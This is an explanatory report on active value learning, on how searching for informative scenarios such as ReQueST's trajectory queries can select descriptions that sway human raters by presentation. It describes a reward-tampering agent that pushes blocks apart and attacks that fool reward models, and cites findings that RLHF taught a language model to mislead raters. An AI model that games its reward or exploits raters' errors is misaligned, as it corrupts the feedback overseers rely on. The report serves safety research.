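# When searching for informative scenarios manipulates the human rater

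## What does it mean to learn values by asking about searched scenarios?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer what people care about, so that a computer system can act on it. The evidence may be what people do, or what they say when asked. One way of asking is to show a person a *scenario*, which is a possible situation or future, and record a *verdict*, which may be a rating, a label, or a choice between two scenarios. The person who gives the verdict is the *rater*. Developers then use the verdicts to train a *value model*, a program that predicts how good a rater would find scenarios that no rater has judged. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, such a program is usually called a reward model.

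Developers can write scenarios by hand or draw them at random, but raters' time is expensive, so an optimisation procedure can instead search for the scenarios where a rater's verdict would improve the value model most. This can save a lot of rater time. But the procedure then picks the few descriptions a person will read from an enormous number of possible ones, and some descriptions sway a reader for reasons that have little to do with what they describe.

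### Why ask about rare cases

A record of ordinary situations often cannot tell one set of values from another. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, explain this with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A train is heading towards some people, and the conductor can divert it to another track, where it may hit others. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, sends the train wherever fewer people come to harm. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and prohibitions, refuses in this example to turn the train on anyone who was safe. With some small numbers filled in, the views compare like this:

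| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | stay | stay |
| 3 | 0 | divert | divert |
| 1 | 5 | stay | stay |
| 5 | 1 | divert | stay |

If the training data hold only cases like the upper three, a value model built on either view fits them perfectly, and another million such cases would not separate the two. A single verdict on the bottom case would separate them, but that case rarely occurs, so a system that waits for it may first see it when the decision is real. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the general rule that if two models of the same type agree on every labelled example but disagree on an unlabelled one, that example lies in the region of uncertainty and its label is worth having.

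Hypothetical questions are only sometimes a better source than labels on real examples. Reddy and colleagues compared the two in three simulated tasks. In two of them, recognising handwritten digits and steering to a goal on a flat map, hypothetical questions worked better when the test situations differed from the training data. When the two matched, labels on real examples did as well or better. In the third task, a car-racing game, hypothetical questions worked better even though training and test started from the same conditions, mostly because the real drives were too similar and seldom left the road. Hypothetical questions also suit distant futures, since nobody has ordinary data about them.

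The other reason to search is that it can take far fewer verdicts from the rater. Wang and Dughmi (2026) give a standard example in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, a rule with a single cut-off. For instance, a rater might accept any journey to work up to some limit and reject anything longer. Finding that limit to within a thousandth of the scale takes on the order of a thousand verdicts on randomly drawn journeys, because few of them fall near it. A program that chooses the journeys can test the middle of the scale, then the middle of the half that must contain the limit, and so on, and it needs only about ten verdicts. This calculation assumes that every verdict is correct, which matters later in this report.

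Practical savings are smaller but still useful. Settles describes a program that learned to tell baseball articles from hockey articles. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 81 per cent when it chose which articles were labelled and 73 per cent when they were chosen at random. Stanford's course materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, put the possible saving in annotation cost at 80 per cent.

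### The query loop

This kind of learning runs in a loop. The program picks a *query*, a scenario or pair of scenarios to put to the rater, and the rater gives a verdict. The program then retrains the value model on all the verdicts so far and uses the model's new predictions to choose the next query. The method of Reddy and colleagues, which constructs hypothetical behaviours for a user to label, ends the loop when the user is satisfied with the model's predictions. A misleading verdict early in the loop can distort the value model and also affect which queries come next.

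To search, the program needs a number to maximise, which researchers call the *acquisition function*. One common choice is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of predictions among several value models that learned from the same data. Another is predicted approval, where the program shows the rater the scenarios she is predicted to like most, and her ratings expose the cases where the model is wrong.

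How freely the program can search depends on where the queries come from. Random choice involves no search. In pool-based selection, the program scores an existing collection of scenarios and asks about the best of them. In *query synthesis*, it constructs a new scenario, which may resemble nothing that anyone has collected. Wang and Dughmi rank the three in that order, from weakest to strongest, and synthesis can be much stronger than pool-based selection. For example, a rule might weigh two features of a city against each other and draw a straight line between acceptable and unacceptable combinations. If the pool lies along a curve where a line can separate any one point from the rest, then in the worst case the program must ask about the points one by one. A program that can also ask about points off the curve can home in on the line with something like the halving method above.

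Even modest forms of search can help. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), a study of tuning automatic controllers to human preferences, tests a pool-based method and a synthesis method and reports that such strategies can outperform random sampling.

Settles points out that synthesised examples lack the guarantee of being sensible that comes with drawing from a real distribution. The difference is one of degree, though, because a pool of ten million machine-written descriptions also contains plenty of odd ones, and a program that picks the top scorer from it is also optimising hard.

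### Values, verdicts and predictions

Consider a city in the year 2090. Here is one description of it:

> A public agency owns every home in the city. Nobody is homeless, and the average journey to work takes fifteen minutes. About once in ten years the agency moves each household to a different flat, and households may not refuse.

And here is another:

> Marta walks home from work along the canal with her daughter. The trip takes fifteen minutes, the average commute in this city. Nobody here is homeless. A public agency owns all the homes and has one for everyone. It moves each household about once every ten years, and none may refuse. Tonight Marta and her daughter are going to a new home, and the girl runs ahead to find out which window is hers.

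Both versions give the same facts about the city. The version with Marta adds a canal and an excited child, neither of which is evidence of how other residents feel about moving. A writer could as easily have pushed the rater the other way by describing a widower packing up the flat where his wife died. The *content* of the scenario is what happens in it, and the *description* is the text, image or video that the rater sees. A *presentation effect* is whatever part of a verdict comes from the description and not from the content.

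Suppose a rater gives the plain version 5 out of 10 and Marta's version 8. Suppose also that, with time to think and all the facts in front of her, she would settle on 5 for this city however anyone described it. That 5 reflects her *considered values*, what she would endorse when well informed and after reflection, and these are what value learning is meant to capture. The 8 is her verdict. A value model, meanwhile, might have predicted 9 for Marta's version before she read it. The distance between the prediction and her considered values then has two parts:

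prediction − considered value = (prediction − verdict) + (verdict − considered value)

9 − 5 = (9 − 8) + (8 − 5)

The gap of 1 is model error, because the value model wrongly predicts what the rater will say. The gap of 3 is rater error, the difference between what she says and what she would endorse. Retraining on her verdict pulls the prediction towards 8, which removes the model error but not the rater error. If all the verdicts have the same fault, training on more of them will only make the value model better at predicting what a misled rater says.

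Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinctions for language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.) They separate correctness, typically judged by several experts without a time limit, from the ratings that individual people give under time pressure, and both of these from the training reward, which imitates the ratings and is easier to obtain. They also explain that rater error is more harmful than error in the reward, because people can recognise and reject a bad output that exploits only the reward, but not one that exploits their own errors. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes similar gaps, in which a system may end up optimising how aligned it appears to human observers, or how well its model fits, instead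 of human values themselves.

Reddy and colleagues show the user the behaviours with the highest predicted reward so that she can mark down the ones that do not deserve it, and in simulation this corrected the model. But their simulated users labelled behaviours from a known, true reward function, so rater error was zero by construction. The favourable results for searched queries are therefore evidence about model error only. Reddy and colleagues concede that a user may not be able to judge behaviour meaningfully in a task like managing a public transit system, and a city is at least as hard to judge.

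### Noisy, confused and manipulated verdicts

A rater's verdict can differ from her considered values in more than one way, and the remedies differ. One way is noise. She may rate the plain description 5 one day and 6 another, even though she understands the question. Her answers scatter around her view, so averaging several of them gets closer to it. Her choices between near-identical scenarios are noisy too. If one city moves households every ten years and another does so every ten years and a month, her choice between them is almost random.

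A confused verdict comes from a question that the rater cannot make sense of. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) warn that people who compare two wholly dissimilar items may lose any common ground for the comparison and then answer unreliably. Synthesised items can be worse. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang asked people to label handwritten characters generated by a program, and many of the images were meaningless hybrids. The equivalent for the city would be a text in which the agency owns every home in one sentence and does not exist in the next. The rater could still type a 4, but it wouldn't be a judgement of anything, and averaging a hundred such answers would make the figure more precise without making it meaningful.

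The 8 for Marta's city is different again. The rater understood the text and answered without hesitation. She may well say 8 again next week, and other raters may lean the same way, so neither asking her again nor adding raters exposes the problem. A working definition of *manipulation* is a change in a verdict caused by features of the presentation that the rater, on reflection, would not accept as reasons. The excited child meets this definition if the rater, on seeing both versions side by side, would say that one invented girl gives her no information about the policy. If she said instead that the story had made her realise how valuable a short walk home is, then it informed her, and her earlier 5 was the worse verdict.

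The usual precautions against noise and confusion do not help here, and may even make the problem worse. The Stanford materials describe the ideal query as one where the model is uncertain but the human can give a clear answer. Nadagouda and colleagues likewise build their method to favour pairs on which people answer with confidence. A moving description can meet both criteria, since the value models may disagree about it because their training data contain few like it, while the rater has no doubts. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulation study of robots that learn preferences, offers some support for the claim about models. It suggests that one standard way of choosing informative queries can favour those on which models disagree merely because they extrapolate differently where data are sparse.

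### How the failure arises without intent

A search for scenarios with high disagreement or high predicted approval can find descriptions that sway the rater by their presentation rather than their content. Her verdicts then enter the training data as if they were judgements of the content, and the value model learns the wrong values.

This is a case of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, credit to Keith Hoskin, with its popularity due to Marilyn Strathern. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players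 on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but selecting only for height will produce a team of very tall people, some of whom play badly. Verdicts are similarly evidence of considered values, and they are most useful as evidence when nobody is selecting scenarios for the verdicts they will draw.

Goodhart's law has exceptions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case, where the goal keeps improving even as the measure becomes less informative about it. Which of these would hold for verdicts on searched scenarios is an open question. The nearest evidence with real people comes from Wen and colleagues, who found that training a language model for approval led people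 to accept more of its wrong answers. Their study shows rater error growing under optimisation on questions with an answer key, but it involved no search for queries and no value judgements.

This can happen even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model that learns to associate long answers with good ones, because informative answers tend to be both. Selecting for high predicted reward then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper distinguishes this from the adversarial case, in which a system actively manipulates the measure. A search over descriptions of the city could similarly come to favor canals and excited children only because earlier texts that contained them got high marks.

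## How does a system search for scenarios to ask about?

Reddy and colleagues describe one such search method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). Its scenarios are *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions, such as fifty frames of a racing game with the steering, gas and brake at each frame. The user labels every step of each trajectory.

### The parts of ReQueST

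The system first needs to generate behaviour that nobody has recorded. Reddy and colleagues recorded a program acting at random in the environment, with no user present, and trained a generative model on the recordings. This model estimates how likely each starting state is, and how likely each next state is given the current state and action. Multiplying these probabilities gives p(τ), the likelihood of a whole trajectory τ. When the states are images, another network compresses each one into a short list of numbers (32 for the racing game), and the search uses these lists instead of pixels.

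The value model sorts each step of a trajectory into one of three classes, good, unsafe or neutral, and each class has a fixed reward. In one task, steering to a goal on a flat map, the rewards are 1, −10 and 0. If the model gives a step a 60 per cent chance of being good, 10 per cent of being unsafe and 30 per cent of being neutral, the predicted reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.4. Reddy and colleagues train four networks on the same labels, each from a different random start, and average their predicted probabilities.

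The query is then the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the acquisition function, which estimates how useful a label would be. The second term penalises unlikely trajectories, and λ, which is zero or more, sets the weight of the penalty. The program looks for the maximum by gradient ascent, changing the trajectory a little at a time in whatever direction raises the sum. Each round of the query loop includes one query for each acquisition function. When the loop ends, an agent acts in the real environment, using the rewards the value model predicts to plan its actions.

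### Four acquisition functions

Ideally J would be the value of information, meaning the improvement in the agent's eventual performance that a label would bring. Nobody can compute that for a realistic task, partly because the designers do not know in advance where the agent will have to work. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes:

| Acquisition function | What the search looks for | What the label should reveal | Query in the racing game |
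|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | trajectories on which the networks differ most | points where the model's predictions are likely to change | the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | trajectories that the model rates best | bad behaviour that the model overrates | the car drives down the road and makes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | trajectories that the model rates worst | whether the model has the right idea of unsafe behaviour, which is rare in ordinary data | the car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
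| Novelty | trajectories far from all labelled ones, whatever their predicted reward | kinds of behaviour missing from the data | the car stands still |

For a single step of a trajectory, the disagreement is

(1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here m is the number of networks, pᵢ is the set of probabilities that network i assigns to the three classes, and p̄ is the average of those probabilities over all the networks. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it equals Σ pᵢ(c) log [pᵢ(c) / p̄(c)], summed over the classes c. The program averages this divergence over the networks, and then over all the steps in the trajectory.

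Suppose one network gives a step a 90 per cent chance of being good and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a second network gives the reverse. Their average is 50–50, and the disagreement score is about 0.37. If both networks give 50–50, the average is the same but the score is zero. The score is therefore high where networks trained on the same labels make conflicting predictions, and uncertainty alone does not raise it.

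The map task shows how queries with the highest predicted reward can expose a mistake in the model. The first labelled examples contained neutral positions in the lower left and a few good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal. The model extrapolated that reward kept increasing in that direction, so the search proposed the upper right corner. The user labelled that corner neutral, and after a few more rounds the proposals clustered inside the goal.

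Novelty is mainly useful early on, while the networks' disagreement is still a poor guide. Reddy and colleagues measure novelty as distance between compressed states, which doesn't always match what a person would call different. On images of handwritten digits, novelty queries helped at first but later wasted labels, because images that were far from the training data by this measure looked to a person like the same few digits.

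### Results with simulated users

In the digit task, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4. In the map task, the agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner at test, close to a trap that the training runs rarely reached. ReQueST could query the rater about any position on the map, including the trap. Its value model learned to recognise every unsafe state in the evaluation data, and its agent never entered one. The comparison methods could query the rater only about what the agent had done. They learned of no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

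This comparison mixes two advantages, since ReQueST both constructs hypothetical behaviour and searches for the most useful examples. To separate them, Reddy and colleagues also sampled hypothetical trajectories at random from the same sources. Searching needed fewer labels than random sampling in the digit and map tasks, and it did much better in the racing game. No single acquisition function was best in every task. Removing the disagreement queries hurt performance in the digit and map tasks. In the racing game, the worst loss came from removing the queries with the lowest predicted reward, because the data otherwise rarely included driving off the road.

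The users, as mentioned earlier, were simulated. On the map, a program checked whether a position lay inside the goal or the trap. In the racing game, it checked whether the car was on a new patch of road, on an old one or off the road. Such a check returns the same label however appealing or confusing the scene might look to a person, so no presentation could have swayed it. (For digits the stand-in was a classifier that compares an image with its nearest labelled neighbours. It could make mistakes on odd images, but not because anything about them moved or flattered it.)

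### Realistic or informative?

The weight λ controls how far the search may depart from ordinary behaviour. Reddy and colleagues varied it in all three tasks. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty, while λ = ∞ denotes a stricter search in which every next state must be the one the generative model predicts from the previous states and actions. The queries at λ = 0 looked less realistic than those at λ = ∞ and clearly scored higher on the acquisition function.

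The best value of λ depended on the task. An intermediate value worked best for digits, λ = 0 for the map, and λ = ∞ for the racing game. Reddy and colleagues had designed the map task so that λ = 0 would do best and λ = ∞ would fail, so that result confirms only that the method works as intended. In the racing game, the training and test conditions were alike, so strange queries were less useful. Reddy and colleagues note that such queries can also be hard for a user to interpret.

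An appendix reports a more worrying result for the racing game. When the program could choose the frames freely, it produced trajectories that Reddy and colleagues call incomprehensible, even at high values of λ. They had to change the search so that each trajectory started from a real recorded state. At each later step, the generative model generated a handful of possible next states, and the search could only decide how to blend them. The resulting queries were easier to understand.

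In the most complex of the three tasks, penalising unlikely trajectories did not keep the queries readable, but limiting what the search could build helped. It isn't clear that the likelihood score was the problem, though. Reddy and colleagues say the new version is also easier to optimise, so the earlier search may have failed to find the likely trajectories it should have preferred. They also judged the queries' readability themselves, and no outside rater saw them.

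### Human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with people. The agent has to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, which it sees in the first person. In one version, it can fall off the edge. In another, its reward depends on the distance between two red blocks, so it corrupts its own reward if it bumps into one.

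Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, and their recordings trained the model that generates the clips. The value model then learned in two rounds. In the first, a contractor labelled 500 clips of random behaviour. In the second, a contractor labelled 200 clips that the program had optimised, 100 for the highest predicted reward and 100 for the lowest. Rahtz and colleagues dropped the other two acquisition functions. Their search chose only the actions, and the generative model filled in every frame from a real starting image, much as in the strict version for the racing game.

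Each label in this study was a curve that the contractor drew with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first round took one person eight hours, and the second took one person two hours. The labels that trained the value model therefore took 10 of the 170 hours of human work, and almost all the rest went into teaching the program what the arena looks like.

The resulting ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average in the version with the edge. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were slips by contractors while they explored. In the version with the blocks, only the ReQueST agent could do the task. The ordinary agent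 pushed the blocks apart to give itself a permanently high reward and collected hardly any apples.

This is good evidence that people can label optimised clips well enough to train a useful agent. It is weaker evidence that the search itself helped, because none of the four comparison agents had 200 more random clips instead of the optimised ones. Performance also levelled off after roughly 250 of the 700 labelled clips.

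The study also has little to do with anyone's values, since the instructions told the contractors what to reward. They were to draw a reward of 2.5 for a distant apple, rising to 10 for one very close, −10 near an edge or a red block, and 0 if the video was too blurry to follow. A contractor following these rules could misjudge a distance, but a clip was unlikely to change her view of what deserved a reward.

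Rahtz and colleagues checked the labels by looking through the curves, training a small model on them, inspecting the ones that the model fitted worst and correcting the errors they found. This procedure is good at catching isolated slips, but it would miss an error that a labeller made consistently, because the model would learn it. They considered building a carefully labelled test set but judged it too time-consuming, and they write that they were not very satisfied with their checks. Because only one contractor labelled each round, they could not measure whether two people would have drawn the same curve. They also do not report whether the labels on optimised clips contained more errors than those on random clips, which is the most important comparison here. They state the method's assumption that a person can recognise an unsafe state on seeing it, and they warn that future systems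 may tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognise.

### Information gain

Many later methods choose queries by *information gain*, the amount by which the rater's answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about her values. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe this as the leading approach when people compare pairs of behaviours. In symbols, the program chooses the query Q that maximises

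H(w | D) − E[H(w | D, Q, q)]

Here w stands for the unknown weights in the rater's reward function, D for her answers so far, and q for her answer to Q. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over her possible answers.

The trolley problem is a simple example. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to a rater being a consequentialist or a deontologist, which is one bit of uncertainty. If there is one person on the current track and five on the other, both types give the same verdict, so the question provides no information. If there are five on the current track and one on the other, their verdicts differ, and a perfectly reliable answer provides the full bit. If the program's model gives the rater only a 95 per cent chance of answering in line with her values, the same question provides about 0.71 bits on average.

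The disagreement score in ReQueST is closely related. If we treat the four networks as equally likely guesses about the user's standards, their average divergence from the mean equals the information her label would give about which guess is right.

Ellis and colleagues argue that choosing questions by information gain wastes some of them, because it treats every weight in the reward function as equally important. Some weights affect only a few behaviours, and many combinations of weights lead to the same behaviour. Their method instead chooses the question whose answer should bring the remaining candidate reward functions closest to agreement on something that matters for the task, such as how they rank the possible behaviours. In tests on a synthetic problem, a simulated assistive robot and texts from Reddit, this method beat information gain by up to 85 per cent.

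Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, raise a related objection about pairs of language model answers. A value model's estimate of how much better the first answer is can be very uncertain even when the model predicts with certainty that it is better. Asking about that pair adds little information about which answer wins. They prefer pairs where the model cannot yet predict which answer the rater would choose, and these tend to be near-ties. Their method selects pairs from an existing pool and outperformed earlier methods in their tests. But near-ties are also the pairs where a slight bias in the wording is most likely to determine the rater's choice.

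All of these calculations need a model of how people answer. Ellis and colleagues simulated their raters with a standard one, in which a person usually picks the option with the higher reward and sometimes slips at random. Such a model allows for noise but not for how a well-told story can sway an answer, so an answer that the story produced counts in full as evidence about the rater's values. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) write that efficient querying assumes that a person's preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, that the model has the right form to express them, and that the answers contain limited noise. They argue that research in moral psychology suggests any of these assumptions may fail for moral judgements.

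### The same search in text

When scenarios are texts, a language model can replace the generative model of trajectories. The simplest way to search is to have it write a very large number of scenarios, score them all and keep the highest-scoring ones.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for scenarios on a large scale to find gaps in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had three language models write requests that bring the two values in a pair into conflict. In one request, a user who is about to address his board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely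 halve the company's computing costs. Here, doing the task as asked conflicts with serving the business well.

Twelve leading models of the time then answered each request. For each of the two values, another model wrote a scale from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (it strongly favours it) and scored all twelve answers on it. A request's disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations. The threshold for keeping a request was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six answers score 1 and six score 4. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 43,960 scenarios on which the models disagreed strongly.

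The filter found scenarios where models failed to comply with their specification more often than random sampling did. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. All five answers were judged non-compliant on 1.1 per cent of random scenarios from the collection, compared with 5.1 per cent of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The three judges agreed with each other only moderately, and no panel of human raters checked their decisions, although Zhang and colleagues examined examples themselves.

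Zhang and colleagues link their score to *query by committee*, the older idea of asking about whatever a group of models disagrees on. ReQueST's four networks learned from one user's labels, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about that user, whereas the twelve commercial models may disagree because their makers wanted them to behave differently. Zhang and colleagues also kept scenarios to help the people who write specifications, and, unlike in ReQueST, nobody used human verdicts on them to train a value model.

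The first versions of the requests were often too neutral to divide the models, so Zhang and colleagues added variants in which the user already strongly favours one of the values. This made the scenarios harder, but it also means that a high disagreement score can come from the slant of a request as well as from the underlying conflict between values. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) takes the opposite approach. The language model GPT-4o wrote its test questions to divide people with different values, and the researchers adjusted the wording to keep out unintended emotional or moral cues.

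Other projects optimise questions as they write them. The generator in *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) writes test items that bring out the greatest differences in values between language models, and the researchers run it again when new models appear. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), which is about testing models' abilities, trains a language model to write questions of a required difficulty, because a fixed bank may not contain the most informative question.

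*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest equivalent of the ReQueST search for text. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low, which combines high predicted reward with disagreement. More than 80 per cent of its attacks on three leading reward models succeeded, and some of the successful answers had no punctuation or random text in the middle. The researchers then added such answers to the training data as the worse answer in a pair without asking people to label them, whereas a query loop would have sent them to a rater.

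People answer questions that language models have written or helped to choose, though mostly about milder matters than moral dilemmas. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang and Zollo, 2025) uses a language model to simulate the answers someone might give, then chooses the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty most. Its tests include opinion polling. One baseline in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) is a language model told to ask one clear, easy-to-answer question at a time, for instance with a scale from 1 to 5. It asks how a user likes information presented, such as how much detail to include.

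*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) tested optimised questions on about 40 paid participants per setting, covering topics such as which news articles they would rather read. The program chose the best comparison as two lists of features. In one version, participants saw only those lists and a description of each feature, so the search could not influence any other wording. This separation is useful because a search over features can pick an unusual combination but cannot add story details to it, such as a canal and an excited child.

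*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, a 2023 study in which language models wrote the questions, checked whether those questions influenced people's later judgements. It compared people who had answered the models' questions with people who had written down their preferences unaided, and found no shift. That is reassuring about ordinary machine-written questions. But the check looked at judgements made after the interview, so it could not detect a question that swayed only its own answer, and a query loop trains the value model on that answer.

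## Why can the search find the rater's weaknesses?

A rater's verdict on a description, H, has three parts:

H = V + P + noise

V is how much the content is worth by the rater's considered values, P is the effect of presentation, and the noise averages out over repeated answers. For Marta's version of the city, V is 5 and P is 3, so the rater gives it 8 on average. The plain version has the same V but a P of about zero.

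The program has no access to V or P. Before the rater answers, it has only the value model's prediction, M:

M = V + P + e

Here, e is the model's error in predicting her average verdict. A search for a high M can find a better city, a more moving description of the same city, or a description that the model overrates, and we can't tell which from M alone.

Her verdicts do not reveal it either, because a rater for whom V is 5 and P is 3 gives the same answer as one for whom V is 8 and P is 0. The program could learn about P by showing one rater the same content in different words, but none of ReQueST's four acquisition functions selects for such pairs.

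### When the rater approves

Showing the rater the scenarios with the highest predicted reward works well if she notices what is wrong with them, as the simulated user did with the overrated corner in the map task. That mistake came entirely from e, because the simulated user was a program that checks coordinates and so had no P.

The value model predicted 9 for Marta's version, and the rater gave it 8. Retraining lowers the prediction to 8, which still includes three points for the story about the child that the city itself doesn't merit. The next search adds a grandmother who has a garden for the first time in her life. The model predicts 9, and the rater gives 9. When the search then adds a street party, the model predicts 10, but the rater finds the description sickly and gives it 6. After the model is retrained on that rating too, the search settles on the child and the grandmother.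 The model now predicts the rater's verdicts correctly, and its top description scores 9 for a city that she would rate 5 on reflection.

I invented these numbers, but the same thing can happen whenever the rater approves of what the search finds. Each verdict reduces e in the region the program is searching. As e shrinks, M approaches V + P, and the search for the highest prediction becomes a search for whatever the rater approves of most. The climb eventually stops where the prose becomes too sickly for her taste, which may be a long way from the best city.

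This also weakens one of the method's safety checks. Reddy and colleagues point out that a user who watches the queries can see what the model rates as best and worst, and can stop when she is satisfied. They consider this safer than finding out what the model has learned by deploying an agent. But in the example, the rater has good reason to be satisfied at the end, because she finds the scenario the model rates best excellent.

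Regular retraining on fresh verdicts is nevertheless a common remedy for overoptimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* contains a calculation of how much it should help. The study used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers then optimised a language model against them. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

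R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original (it is the square root of the KL divergence between them), and α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The score rises at first, peaks and then falls. If developers divide the same distance into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula gains an extra β d log k. The peak then lies k times further out and is k times as high, so four rounds would allow four times as much optimisation before the score turned down. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and the researchers expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

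The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so P was again zero. The researchers say that a mismatch between people's labels and their intent is a second source of overoptimisation, which their experiment leaves out. If a susceptible rater replaced the gold model, R would measure her approval, and retraining would let the search go several times further towards whatever she approves of, including the presentation.

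Using a model as the standard is still common. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also judges summaries of Reddit posts with a golden reward model. Such experiments are much cheaper than asking people, but they provide no information about the errors people make.

### When the models disagree

A search for disagreement can find the rater's weaknesses even though it does not aim for approval. Suppose one model in the ensemble has learned to judge a scenario's content and another has learned to judge its wording. Both can fit the early data perfectly if the good scenarios in it happened to be well written and the bad ones badly written.

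| Content | Wording | Content model | Wording model |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | appealing | approve | approve |
| bad | off-putting | reject | reject |
| good | off-putting | approve | reject |
| bad | appealing | reject | approve |

The search will choose the lower two cases, because the models' predictions differ only there. If the rater judges by content, these are the best questions to give her, since one answer is enough to rule out the wording model. If the wording sways her, her answer leads the program to discard the content model instead, even though that model is the correct one.

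Asking more questions makes this better or worse depending on how often the wording sways her. Suppose the program starts with even odds between the two models and assumes that 95 per cent of her answers reflect her values. Each answer then changes the odds by a factor of 19. If the wording sways her on three questions out of ten, seven answers favour the content model and three favour the wording model. The content model leads by four answers, so the odds in its favour are 19 to the fourth power, or about 130,000 to 1. If the wording sways her on seven out of ten, the same odds favour the wording model.

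The program's calculations cannot show which of these has happened. Assuming 95 per cent reliability, it calculates that each question will yield about 0.71 bits of information on average, as in the trolley example. If the wording decides half of her answers in such cases, her answers to those questions carry no information about which model is right, but the program still counts 0.71 bits for each.

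A misled rater's answer can also stop the program from asking again. After retraining, all the networks may reward an appealing description, so they no longer disagree about it and the search moves on. Ensemble disagreement can only reveal errors that the networks do not share, and networks trained on one person's verdicts tend to share that person's errors.

ReQueST's other two acquisition functions carry smaller risks of the same kind. A search for the lowest predicted reward favours descriptions that make things look worse than they are. It might find the widower packing up the flat where his wife died, and the model would learn from the rater's horror that moving house every ten years is a catastrophe. An agent that relied on this model would avoid some good futures. A search for novelty favours neither approval nor disapproval, so it puts no direct pressure on P, but it leads to unusual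 descriptions, and a rater's reactions to those may be less reliable.

### A numerical illustration

How much harm the search does depends heavily on how presentation effects are distributed. The figures below are only illustrative, because I know of no measurements of these quantities for descriptions of possible futures.

Suppose the program has been retrained enough to predict the rater's average verdict on any description. Let V and P be independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, so that a score of zero means an average description. V has a standard deviation of 1, and P has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the verdicts is then √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12.

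If the program draws 1,000 descriptions and keeps the best, the winner will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of about 3.6. The expected share of this score that comes from real worth is

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(P)) = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives this rule for a measure that equals the true goal plus independent noise. About 2.9 of the winner's 3.6 points are therefore real worth, and 0.7 come from presentation. The program overrates the winner, but the winner is still far better than an average description, and searching through more descriptions would find an even better one. If presentation varied as much as real worth, the winner would score about 4.6 and be worth 2.3. The exaggeration would be larger, but the search would still be useful.

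Now suppose that one description in 10,000 has a presentation effect of +10, perhaps because it tells a story that this rater finds irresistible. The best ordinary description out of 10,000 scores only about 4.3, so the search picks the one with the +10 effect almost regardless of what its city is like.

| Descriptions searched | Chance that at least one has P = +10 | Winner's real worth if none does | Winner's real worth on average |
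|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
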